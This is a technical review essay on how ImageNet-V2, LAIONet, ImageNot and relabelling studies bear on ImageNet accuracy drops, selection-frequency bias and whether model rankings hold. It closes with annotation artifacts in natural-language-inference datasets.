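In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNet-V2, by repeating ImageNet's steps as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of ImageNet's pictures, for photographs from a similar period. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers checked each image against its proposed label, as ImageNet's workers had. The researchers also mixed in some of ImageNet's validation images to measure how often the same workers would select the originals as matching their labels.

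They used these votes to make the new set comparable with the old one. If 40% of a class's validation images had a selection frequency (the share of workers who tick an image) between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images would also come from that range.

Models still did much worse on the new images. Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which the team compares to losing about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relationship well:

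$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent. By this formula, a model that scores 60% on ImageNet would lose 13.6 points, and one that scores 80% would lose 11.4.

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here *L* is the error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the much larger supplies of images they were drawn from. The first part measures how far researchers have tuned the model to the old test set, and the last is sampling error, which is only about one point with 10,000 images. Tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, though the experiment can't rule out tuning that affected every model equally.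 The most likely explanation is the middle part, which means that the new images are harder.

To find out how much the vote matters, the team built two more versions of ImageNet-V2 from the same pool of candidate images. One used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. In this experiment, workers selected ImageNet's validation images 71% of the time on average.

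| Version of ImageNet-V2 | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten most popular per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Models scored higher on the images workers ticked most often than on ImageNet. The choice of filter moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the range of scores among all the convolutional networks in the study that improved on AlexNet. The team could also have made a harder test than any of these three from images that, on average, more than half of the workers had ticked.

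Wrong labels probably don't explain the differences. The researchers looked through all three versions and removed the mistakes they found. They missed many, but ImageNet-V2 has about the same share of wrong labels as ImageNet.

The first row of the table is odd, though, because workers ticked the matched images slightly more often than ImageNet's own, but models scored almost 12 points lower on them.

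### Why ten votes are not enough

An image's true selection frequency is the share of yes votes it would get from an unlimited number of workers, and ten votes give only a rough estimate of it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the estimate is not too high or too low on average, but the best guess about the true frequency depends on both the estimate and where the image came from.

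Say that there are only two kinds of image, with true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6, and that eight of ten workers tick a particular image. The chance of getting exactly eight yes votes is

$$\binom{10}{8}\,0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.194 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \binom{10}{8}\,0.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.121$$

for the first and second kind. If 80% of the images in the pool are of the first kind, the probability that this is one of them is

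$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.121} \approx 0.865$$

and its expected true frequency is 0.865 × 0.9 + 0.135 × 0.6, or about 0.86. If only half of the pool is of the first kind, the same calculation gives 0.78. The two images have the same measured frequency of 0.8, but the one from the better pool is probably easier to recognise.

ImageNet is like the better pool because its images have already passed a vote. The new Flickr candidates had passed nothing. When the researchers matched an ImageNet image with a Flickr image that had the same measured frequency, the Flickr image was therefore more likely to have had a lucky set of voters. More votes reduce the difference but don't remove it:

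| Share of the pool with a true frequency of 0.9 | Expected true frequency if 8 of 10 say yes | If 32 of 40 say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Engstrom and colleagues derive a more general result for true frequencies that vary smoothly. They assume that the frequencies of the Flickr images follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. ImageNet's frequencies follow the same curve with α raised by one, which shifts them upwards. After matching on *n* votes per image, the new dataset is a mixture. Part of it has ImageNet's frequencies, as intended, and the rest still has Flickr's. The part that still has Flickr's is

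$$\frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

If α and β are both 2, this is 29% with 10 votes and 9% with 40. It never reaches zero, however many workers vote.

Recht and colleagues could not have noticed the problem by checking their averages, because they had used the same votes to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. All the recorded flips of the chosen coins are heads, so we could discover that the coins are fair only by flipping them again.

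They did the equivalent by asking 40 new workers about each image, with images from both datasets in the same grids. This time the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas ImageNet-V2 had previously been two points ahead.

Both averages are well above those in the first experiment. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with a record of good work, and they think these changes made the answers more reliable. The average for ImageNet's validation images rose from 0.71 to 0.85 because different workers answered under different conditions. A rule such as "at least 70% of workers agree" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who the workers were.

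The bias also shows up in Recht and colleagues' original votes. Matching with five votes per image instead of ten made the estimates noisier and widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14. Engstrom and colleagues also chose images using one group of five workers and checked them against the remaining workers' votes. The first group had overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

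### How much of the drop is left

What would a model have scored if the matching had worked? We would need its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 images at each true selection frequency *s*, weighted by how common that frequency is in ImageNet:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \int \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid s(x) = s]\; p_1(s)\, ds$$

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the model is right about image *x* and 0 if it is wrong, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the distribution of true frequencies in ImageNet. Nobody can observe the true frequencies, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the result in three ways:

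| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points |
| Treat the frequency from 40 votes as the true one | 5.7 |
| Correct that result with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fit a model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The jackknife repeats the calculation with one worker's votes left out at a time. The change shows how sensitive the answer is to the number of votes, and so roughly how much further it would move with unlimited votes. The last method assumes that the true frequencies follow a mixture of three beta distributions and fits that mixture to the votes.

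On the last estimate, the faulty matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70% of the drop. That number depends on the fitted curves having roughly the right shape. The 5.7-point estimate doesn't use fitted curves and probably still contains some of the same bias, so it is fairly safe to say that the matching explains at least half of the drop.

Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from how people chose the images. Engstrom and colleagues mention that some workers say yes more readily than others, a difference their calculation ignores. The crowd's standards may also have changed over the years. ImageNet's images satisfied the original workers and then did well with the new ones, while ImageNet-V2's had to satisfy only the new ones. Both effects are hard to measure without more information about the two experiments.

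The adjustment also lowers the slope of the line that relates scores on the two test sets. By Engstrom and colleagues' figures, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.13 extra points on ImageNet-V2 before the adjustment and 1.01 (with an uncertainty of 0.09) after it. The newer models' smaller drops in score may therefore have been a by-product of the harder images.

The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is still real. Models do worse on photographs that fewer workers select, and the dataset contains more of these than its builders intended.

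Three of ImageNetV2's four builders later worked on *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which still uses the matched version by default. They reply to Engstrom and colleagues that, even if the matching explains the drop in accuracy, we should want models to do equally well on both test sets because people do. Their evidence comes from Shankar and colleagues, who tested people on both.

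This is a good reason to keep testing on the harder images, but it doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues' explanation of why scores fell, because it is about whether models ought to cope with those images. The people in the comparison had also studied the classes, but ordinary crowd workers ticked ImageNet-V2's images less often than ImageNet's, so the two sets are not equally easy for everyone.

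### Does ImageNet-V2 have more objects per image?

Anzaku and colleagues propose a different explanation. By their count, about 48% of ImageNet-V2's images have more than one correct label, compared with about 16% of ImageNet's. Models have lower top-1 accuracy on such images, so a test set with more of them would produce lower scores.

Matching on selection frequency wouldn't have kept out images with several objects. A worker who sees a whippet next to a tennis ball can easily confirm that there is a whippet, but a model may answer "tennis ball". Tsipras and colleagues found that classes with higher selection frequencies are generally easier for models. There are some clear exceptions, and the researchers suggest that images with several objects may be one reason for them.

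The two percentages are hard to compare because they come from different labelling procedures. For ImageNet, Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL, which leaves out many secondary objects. For ImageNet-V2, they used labels from their own earlier project. Shankar and colleagues had the same experts label 1,000 images from each dataset and found multiple correct labels on 30.0% of ImageNet's images and 34.4% of ImageNet-V2's. Anzaku and colleagues cite these figures as consistent with theirs, but the gap between the datasets is 4.4 points in Shankar and colleagues' figures and 32 points in their own.

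In Tsipras and colleagues' sample, top-1 accuracy was about 13 points lower on images with several objects than on the others. If the same gap holds for ImageNet-V2, raising the share of these images by 4.4 percentage points would lower a model's score by roughly 0.6 points. Even the full 32% would lower it by only about four points, a third of the drop.

Anzaku and colleagues also compared the scores of 315 models on the two datasets. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2. When they accepted any correct label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

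Part of this shrinkage must come from the labels. Suppose both datasets contain a photograph of a whippet with a ball, and a model answers "tennis ball" each time. If the ReaL labels omit the ball and the ImageNet-V2 labels include it, the model is marked wrong on ImageNet and right on ImageNet-V2. More complete labels make a dataset look easier. To measure the effect properly, the same people would have to label both datasets by the same rules.

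On a third score, in which a model gives as many answers as the image has labels, the gap was 0 to 6 points. This score gives equal weight to the group of images with one label, the group with two, and so on, so it should remove the effect of having more multi-label images. But the formula in the paper can't have produced the reported results, because it also counts as correct every absent class that the model rightly leaves out, and nearly all of the 1,000 classes are absent from any one picture. A model that got all nine objects in a picture wrong would still score 98%, yet the paper reports scores of around 70%.

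It is reasonable to conclude from Anzaku and colleagues' results that top-1 accuracy somewhat exaggerates the drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. The results don't support their stronger conclusion that models do at least as well on ImageNet-V2, since a difference between the datasets remains when they compare images with the same number of labels. The exaggeration can't simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues explain, because some images may have both several objects and a low selection frequency.

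### Choosing pictures by their captions

ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 both relied on people looking at images to filter them. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) instead selected images using only the text that accompanied them. They drew these images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images and captions from web pages, and called the resulting dataset LAIONet.

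To enter LAIONet, an image needed a caption that contained one of the names of an ImageNet class, and about 21 million captions did. The caption also had to be close enough in meaning to the class's name and dictionary definition, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. This second test deals with words that have several meanings. "Puma", for example, is another name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to a brand of sportswear. After dropping images that matched more than one class and a few other kinds, Shirali and Hardt were left with 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

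Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on the validation set, and most of the highly accurate ones lost at least 10. Models first trained on ImageNet's full list of about 22,000 classes lost slightly less. Accuracy is another 5 to 10 points lower when classes are weighted by how many images they have in LAIONet instead of equally. The result doesn't depend much on how strict the text filter is. With only the 50 images per class whose captions fitted best, accurate models still lost 7 to 10 points.

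The researchers then used CLIP to measure how alike the images in each class are. CLIP turns each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and two images are similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. Models also did worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with a causal argument. Let *y* be a class and *x* a photograph of it. Among the photographs that get into a dataset, the probability of seeing *x* is

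$$p(x \mid y, \text{chosen}) = p(x \mid y)\;\frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{chosen} \mid y)}$$

If the choice depends only on a caption such as "our whippet", and the caption reveals nothing about the picture except the class, every photograph of a whippet has the same chance of being chosen. The fraction is 1, and the dataset shows whippets in all the ways people photograph them. If someone looks at the picture before deciding, the fraction is larger for clear photographs and smaller for awkward ones, so the dataset overrepresents clear ones. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an "information bottleneck" because it lets very little about the picture influence the choice.

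LAIONet and ImageNet differ in other ways too. LAION's web pages date from 2014 to 2021, several years after most of ImageNet's photographs, and they include shops and news sites as well as people's albums. Either difference could make LAIONet's images more varied. The best evidence for the causal argument therefore comes from comparisons within one source.

The three versions of ImageNet-V2 all come from the same Flickr candidates but differ in selection frequency. The version with the lowest selection frequency has the most varied images, about as varied as LAIONet's. As selection frequency rises, the images become more alike and closer to ImageNet's. Most models lose about as much accuracy on the least selective version as on LAIONet.

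In the journal version of their paper, Shirali and Hardt (2025) added the reverse experiment. They built four more datasets of about the same size as LAIONet, gradually loosening the caption requirement and tightening a new requirement that the image be similar to the class description, as measured by CLIP. The more the choice depended on the image, the more alike the chosen images became, until they were less varied than ImageNet's. The results were even stronger when they measured variety with models other than CLIP. The experiment shows that choosing by the image can narrow a class, but it doesn't show how much ImageNet's voters narrowed its classes, because the images were chosen using CLIP and not by crowd workers.

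Two further tests use a third of ImageNet's training images, for which other researchers have recovered the original Flickr captions. In the first, some captions fit many other classes better than the labelled one, so the text alone is unlikely to explain why those images were chosen. In the second, Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for images with nearly the same captions, and the results were more varied than ImageNet's images in almost 70% of the classes. Both tests provide weaker evidence, because ImageNet's builders may have found the images through text that nobody has recovered, and the second test again compares images from different sources.

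We can't tell from this argument what narrowed the range of images. Shirali and Hardt mainly suspect the workers, but a search engine may also have used how pictures looked to rank its results.

### How good are LAIONet's labels?

Shirali and Hardt inspected some of LAIONet's images and concluded that the text filter mostly picks out the intended meaning of a class name. But they give no error rate, and they didn't have annotators check the labels systematically. A caption that mentions a whippet may belong to a photograph of a dog coat or a racing trophy. Such mistakes would lower the models' scores and make a class look more varied, the two results that Shirali and Hardt want to explain.

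Shirali and Hardt's main answer is that LAIONet's images can't be much harder or much more often mislabelled than ImageNet's, because CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differs by only two points. But CLIP had already been used to select LAIONet's images. LAION's makers kept only pairs in which CLIP scored the image and caption as a match, and Shirali and Hardt then kept only captions that CLIP scored as matching the class, so it isn't surprising that CLIP's predictions tend to match the labels. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have a related advantage because its text and image halves were trained together.

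Label errors could also affect the experiment with the four datasets, because a stricter image requirement removes trophies and dog coats mislabelled as whippets along with awkward photographs of real whippets. Label errors are less likely to explain the differences between versions of ImageNet-V2, because its builders checked every picture and removed the mistakes they found.

LAION had already used CLIP to filter out images that matched their captions poorly, so LAIONet's images were not chosen by text alone. This filter probably removed some awkward photographs, and a dataset selected without looking at the images might be even more varied.

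LAIONet is therefore good evidence that ImageNet contains a narrower range of images than the web does, but the drop of 5 to 12 points is not a reliable measure of how much this lowers the models' accuracy. Having annotators check a few hundred of LAIONet's images would show how much of the drop comes from wrong labels.

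## Whether model rankings survive

Models score much lower on ImageNet-V2 and LAIONet than on ImageNet, but their order hardly changes. The best defence of ImageNet rests on this stable order. A researcher with a new method mostly wants to know whether it beats the old one, and a benchmark that ranks methods correctly can show this even if its scores are inaccurate.

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a version of this defence. They think the evidence is too weak to show how often a model will be wrong on other images, but good enough to show which model is better. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) go further in *ImageNot*, arguing that a benchmark's main purpose should be to rank models reliably, and that it may not need clean labels to do so.

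In the equation *S* = *A* + *U* − *M*, the order is safe as long as *U* − *M* is about the same for every model, or differs by less than the models differ in *A*. Wrong labels can reverse an order when some models repeat them much more often than others. Whether this happens in practice depends on what "the ranking survives" means, and researchers use the phrase for at least four claims:

| Claim | How to test it |
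|---|---|
| A method that does better on ImageNet also does better on other data | Train the same methods again on a new dataset |
| A trained model that scores higher on ImageNet also scores higher on new images | Run the finished models on another test set |
| The winner among close rivals really is the best | See whether small leads hold up on new images and labels |
| ImageNet is fair to models that learned in different ways | See whether corrected labels favour one type of model |

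### Training the same methods on different data

Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether researchers would have ranked the same models highest if they had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset. Earlier tests had too much in common with ImageNet to answer this. Some reused its images, many used its classes, and nearly all evaluated models already trained on it.

Salaudeen and Hardt made ImageNot the same size as ImageNet's training set, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, but as different as they could in other ways. Its classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", are WordNet nouns that ImageNet does not use. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. For each class, they chose the images whose captions were closest in meaning to the dictionary definition, as measured by RoBERTa, a language model that handles only text and so was never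 trained on ImageNet. Nobody checked the labels. The two datasets differ enough that a classifier can identify which one an image comes from 97% of the time.

The test covered nine architectures (network designs, before any training). From best to worst on ImageNet, they are EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Someone who knows this order could keep adjusting the training until it reappeared. To prevent that, Salaudeen and Hardt started from the published ImageNet settings, gave every architecture the same tuning budget, and changed the settings only if a model failed to train.

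The order on ImageNot was identical. Accuracy rose from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for EfficientNet V2 on ImageNet, and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot, so the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. When Salaudeen and Hardt expressed each model's accuracy as a multiple of AlexNet's, the figures for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01. (They have since revised the paper. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who cite a 2026 version, mention six methods instead of nine.)

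Architectures rank in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, even though ImageNot involved no crowd vote and so can't have inherited the mistakes of ImageNet's workers. If the newer architectures had won on ImageNet mainly by exploiting those mistakes, there would be no reason to expect the same order on ImageNot. The matching order is strong evidence that the labelling procedure did not determine which architectures came out ahead.

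The experiment is weaker evidence that the winners are better at recognising objects. Like LAIONet's, ImageNot's labels come from captions and can be wrong. A method that is good at learning whatever pattern the labels follow would do well on both ImageNet and ImageNot. The experiment therefore supports extrapolating from one benchmark to another, but not from benchmarks to the task.

The choice of architectures may also have helped preserve the rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential architectures, judging influence partly by how many software libraries offer them. An architecture that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular enough to be in the test.

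Clean labels do seem to matter for training. Salaudeen and Hardt took networks trained on ImageNet or ImageNot and retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The networks first trained on ImageNet did notably better.

### Datasets that people collected to solve a problem

An earlier study, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019) by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, tested 16 models on 12 other existing image datasets, including CIFAR-10. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models kept their ImageNet ranking almost perfectly. Salaudeen and Hardt add that the rankings matched less closely when the models were trained from scratch on small, older datasets such as Caltech-101, although the correlation remained strong.

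In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) later showed how widely this result holds. They found that the 12 datasets had all come from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet did. So they chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They took 19 architectures already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on each dataset, and tuned the settings extensively.

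With all 19 included, better ImageNet models generally did better on the new datasets too. The trend faded among those above 70% on ImageNet, to which the last two columns refer:

| Dataset | What the images show | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 14,071 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | Retinas of people with diabetes | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
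| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in cells | 22,582 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin lesions | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Leaves of a food crop | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT | Land seen by satellite | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points out of 100 on each dataset's own measure. They are better evidence than the correlations, which are low partly because the table leaves out the weak models. Leaving them out lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same, but it doesn't by itself flatten the slope.

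Small gains don't mean that ImageNet ranks these architectures wrongly. The choice of architecture hardly matters on the cassava leaves, where ten extra points on ImageNet correspond to a gain of about 0.2 points and the standard error of a score on the 4,279 test images is about 0.5.

One possible reason is that the datasets are so easy that every decent model scores near the maximum. This may be true of EuroSAT, where most models score around 99%. Fang and colleagues showed that it isn't true of the retina dataset, which came from a Kaggle contest. The winning entry scored 0.936 on the contest's measure of agreement with clinicians, and one of its networks reached 0.927 by itself. After Fang and colleagues added more varied training images, extra data and higher resolution, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Both models had plenty of room to improve, but using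 the better ImageNet architecture did not raise the score.

These results limit the claim that methods that do better on ImageNet also do better elsewhere. They are weak evidence about whether crowd labelling pulled ImageNet away from object recognition, because grading a retina is a different task. The camera-trap images are closest to ImageNet's task, and better architectures brought a modest gain on them. But the largest gain was on pictures of proteins, so the results don't depend only on how much a dataset looks like ImageNet.

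### Why the two experiments disagree

ImageNot and the six practical datasets differ in several ways at once:

| | ImageNot | Fang and colleagues' datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The web | Cameras, clinics, satellites and so on |
| Training images | About a million | Under 50,000 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 2 to 28 |
| Starting point | Untrained networks | Networks that had learned from ImageNet |
| Models behind the main result | All, including AlexNet | Those above 70% on ImageNet |

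Some of the disagreement comes from AlexNet, in the last row. It is far behind every other model, so a correlation that includes it will be high on almost any dataset. AlexNet can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the stronger architectures also kept their order on ImageNot.

Training from scratch is probably not the reason. Fang and colleagues cite a study of 500 networks by Tuggener and colleagues, who found that accuracy on several other datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they were pretrained on ImageNet. The remaining possible reasons are the size of the datasets, the number of classes and the source of the images. Training the same architectures on a few thousand images from ImageNot would help to separate the effect of size from that of source.

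Until someone does this, the claim about methods is well supported for large collections of web images with many classes. It is poorly supported for small, specialised datasets, at least among methods that already do well on ImageNet.

### Running finished models on new images

Results on ImageNet-V2 and LAIONet suggest that trained models that score higher on ImageNet also score higher, without further training, on other pictures of the same classes. LAIONet is the stronger test because nobody voted on its images.

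Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, asked the same question about twelve self-supervised methods. These train a network on images without labels, for example by teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph. Only the last layer then learns from ImageNet's labels. All twelve methods used the same architecture, ResNet-50, so they differed only in how it learned. Here are five of them, with their ranks among the twelve in brackets:

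| Method | ImageNet | ReaL labels | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% (1) | 81.4% (1) | 61.4% (1) | 18.9% (7) | 19.2% (8) |
| SwAV | 75.0% (2) | 81.3% (3) | 61.3% (2) | 18.7% (8) | 19.3% (7) |
| MoCo | 74.4% (3) | 81.3% (2) | 61.1% (3) | 24.4% (1) | 26.1% (1) |
| BYOL | 73.1% (6) | 80.1% (4) | 59.7% (6) | 20.6% (2) | 21.4% (3) |
| SimCLR | 67.5% (10) | 74.7% (10) | 52.8% (12) | 15.1% (12) | 15.2% (12) |

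Across all twelve models, ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on ReaL's labels and on ImageNet-V2. The correlation drops to about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A.

The agreement with ReaL is only limited evidence that the rankings survive, because ReaL uses the same photographs and keeps most of the original labels. ImageNet-V2 was built by following ImageNet's steps, so it may contain the same kinds of mistakes. The disagreements also need careful interpretation. Scores on ImageNet-A range only from 1.1% to 3.3%, and its images were chosen because they defeat ResNet-50, the architecture all twelve models use. The ranking on ImageNet-A may depend more on how the images were chosen than on how well the models recognize objects.

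The results on renditions and sketches are stronger evidence that rankings can change. MoCo is 0.7 points behind DINO on ImageNet but 5.5 points ahead on renditions, a difference much too large to be chance. ImageNet scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for drawings. But if the task is to recognise objects in photographs, drawings are outside it, and the order of finished models stays largely the same on photographs similar to ImageNet's.

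### When the leaders are close

Most new methods beat the previous best by a small margin, so researchers often care about how models with nearly equal scores rank. A correlation of 0.99 is little evidence that this order survives, because it comes mainly from the gap between good and mediocre models. In Ozbulak and colleagues' comparison, the method Barlow Twins fell from fourth place on ImageNet to seventh on ImageNet-V2. The fall is not meaningful, because the methods in places four to seven on ImageNet-V2 are within 0.2 points of one another and the standard error of a single score is about half a point. Its fourth place on ImageNet was not meaningful either, since it led the method in sixth by only 0.1 points.

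Training adds more variation, because the same architecture gives slightly different results each time it is trained. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each model three times on CIFAR-10 and found that the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. They report no repeated runs for ImageNot, so some neighbouring models in its "identical" order could have swapped places. The winner also depends on the test conditions, since ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both datasets when Salaudeen and Hardt altered the test images by blurring, cropping and similar changes.

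Correcting the labels changes the order less than one might expect. Guo ranked 103 classifiers on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, before and after correction. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

if there are no ties. There are 5,253 ways to pair 103 models, so a tau of 0.93 means that about 180 pairs changed places, or 3.5%. This is reassuring because the labels were so bad, with no correct answer for about a third of the images. But it is an average over all pairs, and most of them are too far apart to change places easily.

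A small lead on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, even when the labels are right.

### Models that learned in different ways

The full relabelling of the validation set by Volkov and colleagues shows which leads depend on the labels. The ten models they tested make 45 pairs. From their accuracies before and after correction, we can count how many pairs change places:

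| The two models in the pair | Pairs | Changed places |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in the same way | 12 | 0 |
| One used ImageNet's labels, the other captioned web images | 12 | 4 |
| One is a multimodal language model, the other is not | 21 | 0 |

In all four changes, the model that moves up learned from captions. EfficientNetV2 drops from third place to fifth, behind two SigLIP2 models, and DINOv3 drops from fifth to seventh, behind SigLIP and the smaller SigLIP2. Two of the new leads are about 0.2 points, little more than the standard error of one score. The other two are about 0.75 points and are unlikely to be due to chance.

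The size of a model's lead doesn't fully explain whether it survived the correction. DINOv3's lead of 1.6 points over SigLIP did not survive, but EfficientNetV2's lead of only 0.6 points over DINOv3 did. EfficientNetV2 and DINOv3 both use ImageNet's labels. Models trained in the same way seem to gain about equally from ImageNet's mistakes, so the mistakes mostly cancel out when those models are compared.

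The earlier stage of the same project shows a similar pattern. In the accuracies that Kisel and colleagues report for 13 models on 625 classes, five pairs of models swap ranks. Each pair again has one model that used ImageNet's labels and one that learned from captions, and the caption-trained model always moves ahead. The two studies share models and images, so this is not independent confirmation.

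The multimodal language models stay at the bottom in both studies because they start so far behind, but the original labels exaggerate the gap. GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by 18.8 points on the original labels and 13.7 on the corrected ones. The order almost reverses on the mislabelled images, but there are too few of them to change the overall ranking.

For language models, the form of the question can matter more than the labels. Kisel and colleagues asked each model to choose from a list of all 1,000 classes, and separately let it answer freely and matched the answer to the nearest class name. On ImageNet's recorded labels, the results were:

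| Model | Chooses from the list | Answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 62.0% |

InternVL3.5 ranks second of the four models by one method and last by the other, partly because LLaVA-OneVision often gives an answer that isn't on the list, which counts as wrong. A classifier trained on ImageNet can't make this mistake, so a ranking that includes both types of model partly measures how well a model follows the answer format.

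Corrected labels can also change a conclusion about a whole type of model. Guo studied 22 models that learned from captioned images and measured their effective robustness, which is how far their scores on a harder test are above or below what their ImageNet scores would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, correcting the labels moved the models from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it. Outside the ImageNet half of the test, AI judges made the corrections, using a list of possible answers that came partly from a model of the same type. On the ImageNet half, which people had relabelled, the models also improved, but they still scored 8.4 points below the prediction, compared with 12.5 below before correction.

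## Whether the fault lies with crowd workers or with the pipeline

Volkov and colleagues attribute ImageNet's missing labels and overlapping classes largely to its reliance on crowd workers with little training. Inexperience can explain why a worker accepts a millipede as a centipede, but not why ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers, because the builders chose the classes before any worker saw a picture. The trained annotators who relabelled ImageNet also ran into problems that nobody had foreseen.

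Benchmarks made in other ways can help separate the possible causes. If inexperience causes these faults, benchmarks made by specialists should have few of them, whereas if the question causes them, specialists who are asked the same question as a crowd should produce similar faults.

### Writing a sentence to fit a label

Natural-language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences are related. Given the premise "A man is playing the guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "A person is making music" must be true (entailment), "Nobody is on the stage" must be false (contradiction), and "A man is playing to earn money for college" could be true or false (neutral). Researchers built SNLI in 2015 and MultiNLI in 2018, two widely used datasets for this task, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write a hypothesis for each label.

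In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis has no correct label without its premise, since "A person is making music" is true of someone playing a guitar and false of someone asleep. The classifier still chose the right label in many cases because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into habits. Their contradictions tended to contain a negative such as "nobody", their entailed sentences tended to say "a person" where the premise had "a man", and their neutral sentences often added a purpose.

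Even weak habits can raise a score a lot. Imagine 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label. Negatives appear in 40 of the contradictions and in 5 of the sentences for each other label. Purposes appear in 40 of the neutral sentences and in 5 for each other label, and no sentence has both. These numbers are invented, but they show what a model could score without reading a premise:

| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
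|---|---|---|
| Always answer "entailment" | 100 | 33% |
| Answer "contradiction" if there is a negative, otherwise "entailment" | 135 | 45% |
| Also answer "neutral" if there is a purpose | 170 | 57% |

The problem extends beyond SNLI and MultiNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites Poliak and colleagues, who tested ten datasets. In six of them, a model given only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label.

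*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), by Geva and colleagues, used records of the annotators behind MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and found that models learn the habits of individual annotators. If the same people write the training and test items, a model can score higher by learning how they write. ImageNet has a similar weakness, since the same searches supplied its training and validation images.

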